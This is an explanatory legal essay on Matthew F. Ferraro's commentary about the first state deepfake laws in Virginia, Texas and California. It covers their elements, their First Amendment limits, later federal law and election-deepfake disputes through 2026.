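# Matthew F. Ferraro on the first state deepfake laws: Virginia, Texas and California

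## Who Ferraro is and how he approached the first deepfake laws

A deepfake is a realistic video, image or audio recording made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) to show a person saying or doing something they did not. In 2019 Virginia, Texas and California passed the country's first deepfake laws. Virginia extended its crime of spreading nonconsensual pornography (sexual images shared without the consent of the person shown) to fabricated images. Texas made it a crime to create and spread certain deepfakes shortly before an election. California gave victims of sexual deepfakes the right to sue under AB 602 and gave political candidates the same right under AB 730. Matthew F. Ferraro, then a lawyer at the firm WilmerHale, tracked these laws as they appeared and commented on them for clients and reporters. He has worked on deepfakes ever since, in private practice and in government.

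### Career and writings

Ferraro worked in intelligence before he became a lawyer. According to *Matthew F. Ferraro*, his profile at Crowell & Moring, he was at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence from 2006 to 2009, spent a year as a CIA officer, then earned a law degree at Stanford and clerked for three federal judges. In 2019 he was a senior associate at WilmerHale, advising clients on national security, cybersecurity and crisis management. From 2023 to 2025 he was senior counselor for cybersecurity and emerging technology to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and for part of that time he also ran the department's advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure. He then became a partner at Crowell & Moring, which announced the move on 24 June 2025 in *Senior DHS Cyber and Emerging Technology Official Matthew F. Ferraro Joins Crowell*.

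Four of his writings from the WilmerHale years bear on the state laws:

- 6 September 2019: Ferraro's *Texas Law Could Signal More State, Federal Deepfake Bans*, an article for the legal news service Law360, which keeps all but the opening for subscribers. Ferraro took the Texas law, then five days in force, as his lead example and went on to Virginia, California and Congress.
- 25 September 2019: WilmerHale's *Deepfake Legislation*, his nationwide survey of pending and adopted measures. The firm's public page for it offers a short summary.
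- 23 December 2019: WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law*, a client alert that he wrote with his colleagues Jason Chipman and Stephen Preston.
- 12 March 2020: a paper for companies by Ferraro, Chipman and Preston (2020), *Identifying the Legal and Business Risks of Disinformation and Deepfakes*.

Ferraro described the California measures as bills because his survey came out eight days before the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 730 on 3 October 2019. He seems to have thought the description was still accurate in March 2020, when both measures were law, because his paper from that month cites pages 10 to 12 of the survey for its account of them.

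All four pieces are a practising lawyer's work for readers who want to understand their legal position. They describe far more than they advocate, and most of Ferraro's opinions about the state laws appear in press interviews.

### The federal law of December 2019

Congress acted the same year, but much more cautiously. On 20 December 2019 President Trump signed the annual defense policy bill, which contained the first federal provisions on deepfakes. One section required the Director of National Intelligence to report to the congressional intelligence committees within six months on how foreign governments, particularly China and Russia, were using or could use the technology. It also required the Director to notify those committees whenever there was credible intelligence of a foreign deepfake operation aimed at US elections. Another section authorized up to $5 million in prizes for detection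 tools. Ferraro, Chipman and Preston (2020) discussed these provisions in a law journal article, *The Federal "Deepfakes" Law*, the following July.

None of this punished anyone or gave victims a legal claim. The two other federal bills furthest along that December, one passed by the House and one by the Senate, also dealt with research and reports. When members of Congress introduced the Senate bill in June 2019, WilmerHale's *Bipartisan Group of Legislators Unveils Bill to Address Threat of “Deepfake” Videos* (2019) noted that its definition of a forgery made no exception for parody or satire, which civil liberties groups feared such laws could cover. The laws that penalized deepfakes as such were state laws.

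### Conduct and not technology

Ferraro gave his general view of the state laws in two interviews. The first, on 19 September 2019, was with Route Fifty, a news site about state and local government, for its article *States Try to Stop Political Deepfake Videos*. He predicted that legislators would write bills addressing "not deepfake technology per se but the particular conduct" it makes possible, such as creating pornography of a person without their consent or disrupting an election. He expected them to police how the technology is used without regulating the industry.

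Ferraro pointed out that film studios had doctored footage for decades. *Forrest Gump*, for example, put Tom Hanks into archive film of several presidents. He thought the "game-changer" was that many more people could now do this quickly, easily and "with very little source video". He also thought that lawmakers had moved fairly fast.

The second interview appeared in *Deepfakes laws and proposals flood US* (January 2020), an article from the computer security company Malwarebytes. By then the three states had four laws, no two alike, and Ferraro saw this as an example, "in some ways", of the "laboratories of democracy". The phrase goes back to the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, who held that one state may try out a policy without risk to the rest of the country.

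States that legislated later have mostly followed the pattern Ferraro predicted. The prediction was fairly safe, since Virginia and Texas had already legislated in this way when he made it, and California's legislature had just passed its election bill. *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*, from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US politics, counted 46 states with laws on sexually explicit deepfakes on 9 January 2026, and 28 with laws on deepfakes in political communications. The second figure has since grown. Maryland became the 30th state on the list kept by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, according to its *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. By July 2026, MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counted 31, including California and Hawaii, where courts have blocked laws.

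Ferraro was talking about what legislators would write, so bills that failed are also evidence. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo (2025), in *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States*, analyzed 319 state bills from 2019 to 2024 and found that most dealt with political or sexually explicit content, the two kinds of conduct he had named. They also called the overall approach fragmented, while Ferraro had described it more favorably as laboratories. Texas applies its election law for 30 days before a vote, while most states with a time limit use 90. Most states let a political deepfake run with a disclaimer, but MultiState lists four that do not. Colorado also requires the file's metadata to name the tool that made the fake.

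Two facts count against the prediction. First, Tech Policy Press' *Regulating Election Deepfakes* compared state election laws and found that all but those of Texas, Minnesota and New York still refer directly to a tool or method for making the fake, most often AI. This weakens the prediction only slightly, because a law that mentions AI in a definition can still be about deceiving voters. Second, and more seriously, some states have put duties on companies. Public Citizen's *Tracker* of laws on intimate deepfakes, last updated in October 2025, has a separate category for platform requirements, with enacted laws in California and Florida.

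Ferraro was further off on timing. In the Law360 article he wrote that other states and Congress might adopt comparable measures "over the next year". California and Congress did act within months, but Public Citizen's *Tracker* of election bills lists no further state as enacting a law on election deepfakes until Minnesota and Washington in May 2023. Of the 174 state deepfake laws in Ballotpedia's *State Deepfake Laws Hit Record Pace* (2025), 82 percent dated from 2024 and 2025.

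In the Malwarebytes article, Adam Dodge, founder of the nonprofit EndTAB, complained that two of the four deepfake laws then in force did not address pornography, which made up 96 percent of deepfakes online. Far more states now have a law on sexual deepfakes than on political ones.

### The legal ideas behind the laws

Virginia and Texas created crimes, while California created a private right of action, which lets the victim sue the wrongdoer. In a criminal case, a prosecutor decides whether to bring charges and must prove them beyond reasonable doubt, and the penalty is jail or a fine paid to the state. In a civil suit, the victim decides whether to sue, usually has to prove only that the claim is more likely true than not, and can win money or a court order. The victim also has to find the culprit and pay a lawyer, which not every victim can do.

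Either kind of law restricts speech, so it must satisfy the First Amendment. The leading case on false speech is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely claimed in public that he held the Medal of Honor, and a federal statute made that lie a crime. The Supreme Court struck the statute down. Four justices concluded that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. Two more agreed with the result on narrower grounds and thought that a statute more closely tied to actual harm might survive. Laws against fraud, perjury and defamation are constitutional because the lies they punish cause some further harm that the law recognizes.

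This gives legislators a good reason to write the kind of bill Ferraro expected. They can justify a law against using deepfakes to sexually humiliate someone or trick voters by pointing to the harm these uses cause. A ban on all deepfakes would punish falsity alone, even in parody and film-making.

Pointing to a harm may still not be enough to justify a law. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, to laws that single out speech for its content. Such a law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group that Ballotpedia quotes, holds that any restriction on the expressive use of AI must meet this standard. Political speech gets the strongest protection, so election deepfake laws are the more vulnerable to challenge of the two types.

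One way to narrow such a law is to require actual malice, a term from the Supreme Court's libel cases. It means that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it doesn't require spite. Route Fifty reported that Erwin Chemerinsky, dean of the law school at Berkeley, relied on this rule in defending California's election bill, arguing that defamatory speech about public officials loses its protection when the speaker has that state of mind. A candidate must then prove the speaker's state of mind, and Law360's *Deepfakes Remain A Threat Ahead Of 2024 Elections* (2023) named that burden as one possible reason why AB 730 had produced no lawsuits.

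The same article named another, Section 230, a federal law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws. Someone who appears in a deepfake can sue the person who made or shared it, but usually not the site that hosted it. Ferraro and colleagues wrote in March 2020 that none of the new laws disturbed the platforms' immunity and that several measures on deepfakes expressly recognized it. In 2024 California passed a law requiring large platforms to block certain election deepfakes, but in August 2025 a federal judge relied on Section 230 to stop the state from enforcing it against X and the video site Rumble.

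### The 2026 testimony

On 29 July 2026 Ferraro testified before the US Senate Special Committee on Aging, at a hearing on AI and fraud against older people. He spoke for himself, not his firm. *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (Ferraro, 2026) defines a deepfake as realistic media made or altered by AI and "used maliciously as disinformation". The March 2020 paper used the word more loosely and referred to companies developing deepfake technology for innocuous purposes.

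Most of the testimony describes scams, such as fake doctors selling supplements, cloned voices of relatives who need bail, and invented lovers. In February 2020, a Pennsylvania lawyer nearly wired $9,000 after a call from what he believed was a voice clone of his son. Ferraro and his co-authors reported the case a month later, and he told the senators it was still the earliest such case he knew of.

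Ferraro said that agencies were alert to the danger "even though there is no national law on this topic", and added in parentheses that a number of state laws address deepfake harms and frauds. He did not discuss the 2019 statutes. He was referring to deceptive deepfakes of the sort the committee was examining, and a footnote set sexual images aside as a separate matter. Congress has legislated on those images through the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, as MultiState notes. Federal law still did not regulate deepfakes in campaign advertising in June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). That month the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill to create a system for reporting online deepfakes for removal, as reported in Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*, but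 some senators still had First Amendment concerns.

Ferraro did not ask for a new statute and left specific responses to Congress. He recommended public education through places older people trust, such as senior centers and pharmacies; closer coordination between state and federal agencies; and wider use of tools that detect AI-made media or record where a file came from. He also told the committee, citing the adage "If it is illegal without AI, it is illegal with AI," that regulators could use existing law in the meantime.

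He followed much the same principle in 2020. The March paper's list of remedies begins with long-established grounds for a lawsuit, such as defamation and false light (a claim for portraying someone misleadingly). It ends with California's new laws, with the note that they "may also be applicable".

The adage works only where the older law already covers the conduct, and his own example suggests that it may not. Since April 2024 a Federal Trade Commission rule has prohibited impersonating businesses and government bodies. The rule does not cover impersonating individuals, though the commission has proposed adding that, so a call using a grandson's cloned voice falls outside it even if the call is fraud under some other law. Virginia's legislators addressed a similar gap in 2019, when they added fabricated pictures to a statute on real ones.

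## Virginia: adding fabricated images to an existing pornography crime

Virginia had punished nonconsensual pornography since 2014, but it was unclear whether the statute protected someone whose face appeared on another person's naked body. House Bill 2678 resolved this in 2019 by adding fabricated images to the crime. Its sponsor, the Democratic delegate Marcus Simon, had also introduced legislation on revenge porn in 2014. Simon (2019) recounted in *Marcus Simon's Richmond Report* that, a few weeks before the 2019 session, someone tagged him in a Facebook post about software that could put a victim's face into an existing pornographic video. He and the legislature's lawyers drafted an update to the older law, and a subcommittee then worked to exclude cartoons, parody and protected speech from its scope.

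The House passed the bill 99–0. The Senate amended it and passed it 40–0, but the House rejected the amendments. Six legislators from the House and Senate agreed on a final version, which both chambers passed unanimously on 22 February. The governor approved it on 18 March, and it took effect on 1 July 2019.

### The elements of the crime

The crime is in section 18.2-386.2 of the state code. It covers only videos and still images, so a cloned voice alone does not qualify. In the 2019 version, the image also had to show a person totally nude, or undressed enough to expose the genitals, pubic area, buttocks or female breast. How the image was made is irrelevant, and the original text, in Justia's *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty* (2014), already covered images "created by any means whatsoever".

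The 2014 text left unclear whom a composite picture depicts. If a man pastes a colleague's face onto a pornographic actor's body, the naked person is arguably the actor. HB 2678 addressed this by defining "another person" to include someone whose image was used to create, adapt or modify the picture. The picture must be intended to depict an actual person, and the victim must be recognizable by face, likeness or some other distinguishing characteristic.

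The definition does not mention AI, and it covers pictures made with ordinary editing software. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *2019 Legislative Update* (2019), a briefing on new laws for police, described the change as adding "photo-shopped" pornography. It is less clear whether the definition covers a picture generated from a written description, without a photograph of the victim as input. A defendant could argue that nobody used the victim's image, although a court could disagree because the definition uses the word "includes".

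Several accounts of the law, including Ferraro's, quote it as covering "falsely created" images. Those words are not in the act that passed, which LegiScan's *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty* (2019) reproduces. They appear in the version that the security news site Naked Security printed in July 2019 in *Deepfake revenge porn now a crime in Virginia*, and probably come from a draft that legislators later replaced. LegiScan's history of the bill shows a substitute text in each chamber before the final compromise. The enacted definition identifies the victim, while "falsely created" describes only the picture and leaves open whose picture it is.

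The prosecution must also prove the defendant's state of mind. He must have acted "maliciously", which in criminal law roughly means doing wrong deliberately and without excuse. This differs from "actual malice" in libel law. He must also have intended to "coerce, harass, or intimidate", and have known or had reason to know that he had no authority to share the picture.

The law covers only sharing and selling. The week before it took effect, the news site Motherboard reported on DeepNude, a $50 app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. A Virginian who used the app and kept the result to himself would not have broken this law. A neighboring section, the Code of Virginia's *Unlawful creation of image of another; penalty*, punishes making intimate images without consent, but it applies where "the person being recorded" could reasonably expect privacy, and a person who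 alters a holiday photograph has not recorded anyone undressed. Legislators kept the quoted phrase when they amended that section in 2026.

The offense is a Class 1 misdemeanor, with a maximum of 12 months in jail and a $2,500 fine.

### Why amend an old crime

Adam Dodge of EndTAB told Malwarebytes in January 2020 that Virginia's law was the only one to add deepfakes to an existing crime of nonconsensual pornography, and said, "I like that." The article does not include his reasons, but the state code suggests some good ones.

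Because Virginia covers real and fabricated images with a single crime, prosecutors do not have to prove which kind a defendant shared. If the two were separate offenses, a defendant could contest the charge by claiming that a real picture was a deepfake, or the reverse.

Because Virginia amended an existing crime, the other rules attached to that crime also apply to fabricated images. Prosecutors can bring a case wherever someone produced, stored or received the image, which is useful when the parties live in different counties. More importantly, when legislators widened the crime in 2019, they also widened victims' right to sue. Since 2017, the Code of Virginia's *Civil action for unlawful creation of image of another or unlawful dissemination* has allowed anyone injured by conduct that section 18.2-386.2 prohibits to recover compensatory and punitive damages and legal fees, even if prosecutors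 never bring a charge. Victims have two years to sue from the last unlawful act, their 18th birthday or the date they discovered or should have discovered the conduct, whichever is latest.

The drawback is that the old limits also apply to deepfakes. The 2014 law required malice and an intent to coerce, harass or intimidate, and it exempted internet services from responsibility for what other people post.

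Many states have since taken the same approach. DU CAID, which publishes reports on AI legislation, found that states have largely treated sexual deepfakes as an extension of their laws on harassment, stalking or revenge porn.

### How Ferraro described the law

Ferraro's comments on Virginia are short and descriptive. The WilmerHale alert he co-wrote in December 2019 called Virginia the first state to impose criminal penalties for distributing nonconsensual deepfake pornography, and gave the maximum jail term and fine. It left out the malice and intent requirements, so a client could have concluded that any sharing without consent was a crime.

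In March 2020 Ferraro and colleagues listed Virginia's law as a business risk, among new rules that might draw regulators' attention to companies developing deepfake tools for harmless purposes, such as an app for swapping a celebrity's face into a selfie. They wrote that these rules could affect the terms and conditions that companies place on their tools. Virginia's law seems a minor risk for such companies because it requires intent and exempts internet services.

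The same paper discussed sexual deepfakes as a means of extortion and harassment. It cited an October 2019 finding by Deeptrace Labs, a company that tracked deepfakes, that over 95 percent of deepfake videos online were nonconsensual pornography. Ferraro and colleagues gave the example of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist. A fake sex video of her circulated in 2018, evidently in reprisal for her reporting on Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and the harassment that followed put her in the hospital with heart palpitations.

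Deeptrace's figure is good evidence that legislators who began with pornography had chosen the most common use of the technology, but it is weak evidence of how much of that material Virginia's law could reach. Most of the videos showed famous actresses, as Ferraro and Tompros (2021) noted in *New York's Right to Publicity and Deepfakes Law Breaks New Ground*. People who post such videos may want an audience or money rather than to harass the actress, in which case the law does not cover them.

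### New York's law and the gaps in Virginia's

Ferraro wrote the 2021 article with Louis Tompros, a litigator at WilmerHale. New York had just passed a law with two parts. One protects performers' likenesses, including computer-generated replicas, for 40 years after death. The other, in force since May 2021, lets victims of sexual deepfakes sue anyone who shares the image and knew, or reasonably should have known, that the victim had not consented. Consent must be in writing, and labeling the image as unauthorized is not a defense. The law makes exceptions for reporting unlawful activity and for matters of legitimate public concern, but a victim's fame alone does not make an image newsworthy. Victims can win damages, legal fees and a court order against the defendant.

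Ferraro and Tompros thought this most closely resembled California's AB 602. They listed Virginia's law among earlier state measures, but did not compare the two directly or name any gap in Virginia's law. This time they quoted the enacted words instead of "falsely created", but they again omitted the intent requirement.

The main gap in Virginia's statute, compared with New York's, is that it requires intent to coerce, harass or intimidate. Suppose a student makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate, posts it to amuse his friends and hopes she never sees it. In New York she can sue him, because he should have known that she did not consent. In Virginia he has arguably committed no crime, because he lacked that intent. Her civil claim there would also fail, because it depends on the conduct being criminal.

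Two other lawyers, Mirell and Geller (2019), had raised a related difficulty in *Tracking Early State Legislative Efforts To Curb Deepfakes*. They wrote that victims might struggle to show that a distributor acted maliciously and with the required intent, but accepted that a criminal law probably needs such elements. They had a stake in the comparison with California because they had worked on the legal analysis for AB 602 on behalf of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

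Section 18.2-386.2 also does not cover threats, because threatening to release an image is not dissemination. The state's extortion law might cover them. In March 2020 Ferraro and colleagues warned that someone might threaten to release a sexual deepfake of a business leader or a leader's loved one. A bill to add threats to the section, LegiScan's *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; threats, penalty* (2020), died in committee.

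### Why courts have upheld laws of this type

Laws against nonconsensual pornography have done much better in court than election deepfake laws. The highest courts of five states upheld them between 2018 and 2022: Vermont in *State v. VanBuren*, Illinois in *People v. Austin*, Minnesota in *State v. Casillas*, Texas in *Ex parte Jones* and Indiana in *State v. Katz*. Four of these courts applied strict scrutiny. The Illinois court applied a more lenient test because it viewed its law as regulating privacy.

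The subject of the speech explains much of the difference. An election deepfake is political speech, and the candidate can answer it publicly before people vote. A private person's intimate pictures contribute almost nothing to public debate, and no reply can undo the exposure. The Vermont and Illinois courts compared these laws with long-accepted protections for other private information, such as medical records.

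All five cases concerned real images, and the privacy argument fits fabricated ones less well. A deepfake humiliates the victim through a false portrayal, not by revealing their actual body or betraying a confidence. That harm is closer to defamation, and a defendant could cite *Alvarez*, the Medal of Honor case.

Virginia would have two good replies. First, the lead opinion in *Alvarez* relied on the power of true speech to correct a lie, and correction does little for these victims. Dodge told Malwarebytes, in criticizing a federal proposal to label deepfakes, that the people watching such videos "don't care that they're fake." Second, Virginia's law has an intent requirement. The Illinois and Minnesota courts upheld laws that did not require prosecutors to prove any purpose to harass, so Virginia's law is narrower than the First Amendment seems to require. The intent requirement makes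 the law easier to defend, though it also leaves some victims without a remedy.

The closest rulings on fabricated images involve children. Federal appeals courts in 2011 and 2014 upheld convictions of men who had put real minors' faces on sexual pictures of other people. Those decisions support the idea that showing a person's recognizable face is enough to harm them, but they also rest on the special interest in protecting children.

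### Later amendments and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Virginia has amended the section once since 2019. HB 926, in force since 1 July 2024, extended it to images that expose none of the listed body parts but are obscene under state law. This could include a fabricated sex scene in which the bodies are partly hidden. The act also revised the time limit for prosecution, which is now five years from the offense or one year from when the victim discovered it or should have discovered it, whichever is later (LegiScan, *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty*, 2024). The usual limit for a misdemeanor is one year.

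As of August 2026, the intent requirement was unchanged in the Code of Virginia's *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty*. A 2025 bill to create tiered penalties failed, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *Unlawful dissemination of intimate images of another* (2025).

Federal law has since filled several of the gaps. President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025, after only two House members had voted against it. CNN reported that before the Act, federal law covered realistic AI-generated explicit images of children, but protection for adults varied by state. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable adult without consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. For a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must show either that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it, including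 psychological harm. The student who posted a deepfake to amuse his friends could therefore be guilty under federal law. If the victim is an adult, the maximum sentence is two years in prison, twice Virginia's.

The Act also covers threats to publish, as Hinckley Allen's *First of Its Kind Federal Legislation Addressing AI-Generated Deepfakes Signed Into Law* explains, so it applies to the blackmail Ferraro and colleagues described in 2020.

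The larger difference between Virginia's law and the federal Act is in how they treat platforms. Virginia exempts them, while the Act requires them to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a victim's notice, according to BakerHostetler's *Washington State Broadly Criminalizes All Malicious Deepfakes, Expanding on Existing Deepfake Regulation*. Damle, Gass and colleagues (2025), in *President Trump Signs Take It Down Act Into Law*, reported that platforms had one year to set up a removal procedure, making the deadline 19 May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission can treat noncompliance as an unfair or deceptive practice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Forged Faces, Real Liability*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the removal rule has too few safeguards against false complaints and will lead platforms to take down lawful speech.

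The Act does not give victims a right to sue. Bloomberg Government's *Paris Hilton Is the Legal Voice We Need for Deepfake Concerns* argued for a further federal bill that would let them sue for damages starting at $150,000, because survivors would then control the process themselves and not have to depend on overburdened prosecutors.

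## Texas: a crime of making and spreading election deepfakes

Unlike Virginia, which widened an existing crime, Texas created a new one. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019) passed the Senate 31–0 and the House 141–3, and took effect on 1 September 2019. It added two short subsections to section 255.004 of the state's Election Code, which already made it a crime to disguise the source of campaign messages.

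A person who acts "with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election" commits an offense under subsection (d) if he or she both "creates a deep fake video" and causes it to be published or distributed within 30 days of an election. Under subsection (e), the video must be "created with the intent to deceive" and must seem to show a real person "performing an action that did not occur in reality". The offense is a Class A misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in county jail and a fine of up to $4,000.

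### The elements of the crime

Prosecutors have to prove that the maker intended both to influence the election result and to deceive. The first intent is usually easy to show, since almost everyone who makes a campaign video has it, but the second is harder. The law has no exception for satire and no rule about disclaimers, so both matter only as evidence of the maker's intent. A prominent disclaimer would suggest that the maker did not mean to fool anyone, but a jury would have to decide if the disclaimer were faint.

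The person shown does not have to be a candidate, so a fake clip of an election official announcing that the polls had closed early would qualify. The fake does not have to be convincing either. Tech Policy Press found that thirteen states' definitions include a test of whether a reasonable person would believe the media, and that Texas's does not.

The bill's sponsor, state senator Bryan Hughes, explained the 30-day window in *Understand*, a report by the San Antonio television station KSAT. If a fake comes out well before an election, he said, "there's time for folks to do some research" and discover that it is false. In the last 30 days, it could mislead many people about to vote.

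The law covers only video, so a cloned voice on the radio or a doctored photograph falls outside it. Its definition does not mention AI, so it could cover a cheapfake, meaning misleading footage made with ordinary editing, and perhaps even a staged scene with a lookalike actor.

The Texas Legislature's *Tex. Election Code Section 251.006* further limits the deepfake offense by stating that the title containing it "does not apply to a candidate for an office of the federal government". Hughes seems to have overlooked this when he told KSAT that the voters at risk might be choosing a "mayor or president or county commissioner". A prosecutor could argue that the exclusion protects only the candidates themselves and not, say, a party committee. FOX 26's *Cornyn campaign targets Paxton with AI-generated ‘Love Shack’ parody ad* interpreted the exclusion more broadly, saying that the law covers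 state races but not federal ones.

### "And" or "or"

Subsection (d) joins its two acts with "and", so the same person must both create the video and cause its publication. Ferraro opened his Law360 article by saying that Texas had prohibited "the creation or distribution" of such videos, and WilmerHale's summary of the article referred to "publication or distribution". Both phrases may be shorthand, but read literally they describe a wider crime than the one Texas enacted. Route Fifty wrongly said that a Texan who spreads a video made elsewhere would still be liable. Malwarebytes correctly described the offense as "creating and sharing".

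Suppose someone abroad fakes a video of a mayoral candidate taking a bribe and posts it anonymously a week before the vote. Texans who forward it to hurt the candidate commit no offense under subsection (d), because they didn't make it. The person who made and posted it does commit an offense, but is probably beyond the reach of a Texas prosecutor. If the law said making "or" spreading, instead of "and", those Texans would each risk a year in jail.

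The wording also matters when a campaign divides the work. If a consultant makes the video and the candidate pays to air it, neither has clearly both made and spread it, although prosecutors might charge them together under the state's general rules on accomplices.

### Ferraro's doubt about enforcement

Ferraro did not expect many cases. "It's a fair question how many people are going to be prosecuted," he told Route Fifty in September 2019. He thought legislators were probably "trying to make a statement that the behavior is wrong" and then doing their best to prevent it.

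Route Fifty did not quote Ferraro giving a reason. Its reporter separately wrote, just before the quotation, that tracing a viral video to its source can take a lot of time and money, and may fail. That is a sensible worry about anonymous fakes, but it does not explain the best-known Texas disputes since then, in which the campaign behind the video was known.

### The Houston complaint

The first of these came within seven weeks. Houston's mayor, Sylvester Turner, was seeking re-election on 5 November 2019 against Tony Buzbee, a lawyer who had put $10 million of his own money into the race. Buzbee ran an ad about a $95,000-a-year airport internship that Turner had approved. It showed a supposed text message between the intern and the mayor on a phone, along with photographs that Turner's campaign called doctored. KPRC 2's *Mayor Turner calls for criminal investigation of Tony Buzbee* (2019)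 reports that on 17 October Turner called for the district attorney to open a criminal investigation.

Buzbee called the complaint "pure silliness" in FOX 26's *Mayor Turner calls for criminal investigation of Tony Buzbee’s attack ad*. He admitted that the message was an artistic rendering, but said it represented a real one and that "the ad people" had made it. A spokeswoman for Turner complained that the ad had widened the mayor's nose. Buzbee said he would welcome an investigation, and he kept the ad running.

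Eric Devlin, a former prosecutor, ran the forensic firm that reviewed the ad for Turner's campaign. He told KPRC 2, "I am not aware of law that has been broken." Turner still made his own ad about the firm's findings, according to The Texas Tribune's *Drawing Trump parallels, Sylvester Turner battles Tony Buzbee* (2019).

Devlin was probably right, because a wider nose is not an action. The text message comes closer because it implies that somebody sent it, but the ad showed a phone screen, not a person sending it. Buzbee could also have argued that he had not created the images. No charge seems to have followed.

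### Deepfake ads in 2024 and 2026

In 2024 an ad used doctored images to attack Dade Phelan, the speaker of the Texas House. The Texas Tribune (2024) pointed out that the law did not cover it because the images were photographs and because the ad went out just before the 30-day window opened. Andrew Cates, who appeared before a House committee on AI that April, suggested extending the law to radio, sound, speech and text. He also wanted to make the offense a felony, because some groups fear felonies but are unaware of misdemeanors.

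In January 2025 Tech Policy Press called the states' election deepfake laws "largely symbolic", with no apparent prosecutions in the most recent elections. Ferraro had expected something close to this in Texas.

The 2026 campaign brought far more deepfakes, many of them in the Texas race for the US Senate. In March the Republicans' national Senate committee released an 85-second video of a fake James Talarico, the Democratic nominee. The fake Talarico read out the real one's old tweets and added admiring remarks that he apparently never made. Dale reports in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico* that a small, faint label reading "AI GENERATED" stayed on screen for most of the video. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, did not notice the label when he first watched it.

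Talarico's opponent, state attorney general Ken Paxton, went further in September. His ad showed an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. "They are lying about a candidate in this race," Talarico responded.

On 11 September, Asch (2026) reported on Paxton's ad in *Ken Paxton put out an AI-generated attack ad*, before the window for the November election opened on 4 October. Even if the ad kept running after that date, the law did not apply to Paxton under section 251.006, because he was a candidate for federal office.

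The federal exclusion does not apply to the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick. *Criminal complaint filed against Texas Lt. Governor Dan Patrick* (Freemon and Dial, 2026) reports that Patrick's Democratic opponent, Vikki Goodwin, filed a criminal complaint on 22 September over two AI attack ads. According to the San Antonio Current, Patrick had used deepfake technology in an ad that first ran over the Labor Day weekend. But Goodwin complained six weeks before the election, so nothing Patrick had published by then could violate subsection (d) unless he kept distributing it in October.

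In a Republican primary for a state House seat, Kat Wall attacked the incumbent, Angelia Orr, with a video that came closer to meeting the law's terms. It used cloned voices and deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the video ended with a statement that it was a parody made with AI. That statement would make it hard to prove intent to deceive, even though many people mistake parody for the real thing, as the fact-checker Angie Holan told the newspaper.

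None of these videos appears to have led to a prosecution, so Ferraro's doubt has held up well, mainly because the law covers so little. His other suggestion, that legislators wanted to make a statement, is harder to test. The law may have discouraged some fakes in the last month of state races, but campaigns plainly did not see deepfakes as off limits the rest of the time.

### The dispute over free speech

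The Texas Senate Research Center, which analyzes bills for legislators, expected a constitutional challenge. In an analysis quoted by Route Fifty, it accepted that the state probably could not ban deepfake technology altogether, but argued that the state could restrict it narrowly in elections, where the threat might be greatest. Hughes told KSAT that Texas limits speech only when the harm is great and "there's no other way to address it".

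Jared Schroeder, a journalism professor at Southern Methodist University, wanted the law to work but thought courts would probably strike it down. His September 2019 piece, *Texas deepfake law unlikely to survive scrutiny of the courts*, gave three reasons. The first was *Alvarez*, the Medal of Honor case, which favored answering lies with the truth. The second was *Citizens United*, where the Court struck down campaign spending limits defended as protecting democratic debate. Third, he argued that the law would make Facebook or YouTube liable for users' videos, in conflict with Section 230.

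The first reason is the strongest, though Hughes's answer to it is that a correction may not reach voters in time. *Citizens United* is less relevant because it concerned who could pay for political speech, not whether the speech was fabricated. The objection about platforms depends on the same misreading as Route Fifty's. Schroeder described the crime as creating a deepfake "or" causing its publication, but the law requires both, and a site that only hosts a user's video has not created it.

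The National Law Review's *TEXAS DID IT FIRST* (2024) predicted that subsection (d) would survive. It argued that the law targets a clearly defined harm and that its intent-to-deceive requirement protects parody and satire. By then, a Texas appeals court had struck down subsection (b) of the same section, and the state's highest criminal court had agreed to review the decision.

That case was *Ex parte Stafford*. John Morgan Stafford, a Democratic activist in Plano, allegedly sent texts that identified the Republicans in nonpartisan local races and seemed to come from a Republican or conservative campaign. Prosecutors charged him under subsection (b), which made it a crime to represent that a campaign message came from "a source other than its true source". The appeals court worried that this could cover even a volunteer texting from an anonymized number, according to the Texas State Prosecuting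 Attorney's *STAFFORD, JOHN MORGAN, EX PARTE* (2023).

On 4 September 2024 the Court of Criminal Appeals held subsection (b) unconstitutional in *Ex Parte John Morgan Stafford*. Writing for six of the nine judges, McClure (2024) applied strict scrutiny. He accepted that Texas had a compelling interest in honest elections but found the provision far too broad. It covered true statements, anonymous messages and parody, did not require proof that a falsehood was material, and made no exception for social media reposts.

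The opinion does not mention subsection (d), which remains in force, but part of its reasoning could also be used against that subsection. McClure first criticized the required intent "to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election", which appears word for word in the deepfake offense. He wrote that influencing elections is "the essence of political speech", so the phrase excludes almost nothing. He also objected to making citizens depend on a prosecutor's sense of humor, and subsection (d) has no express exception for jokes.

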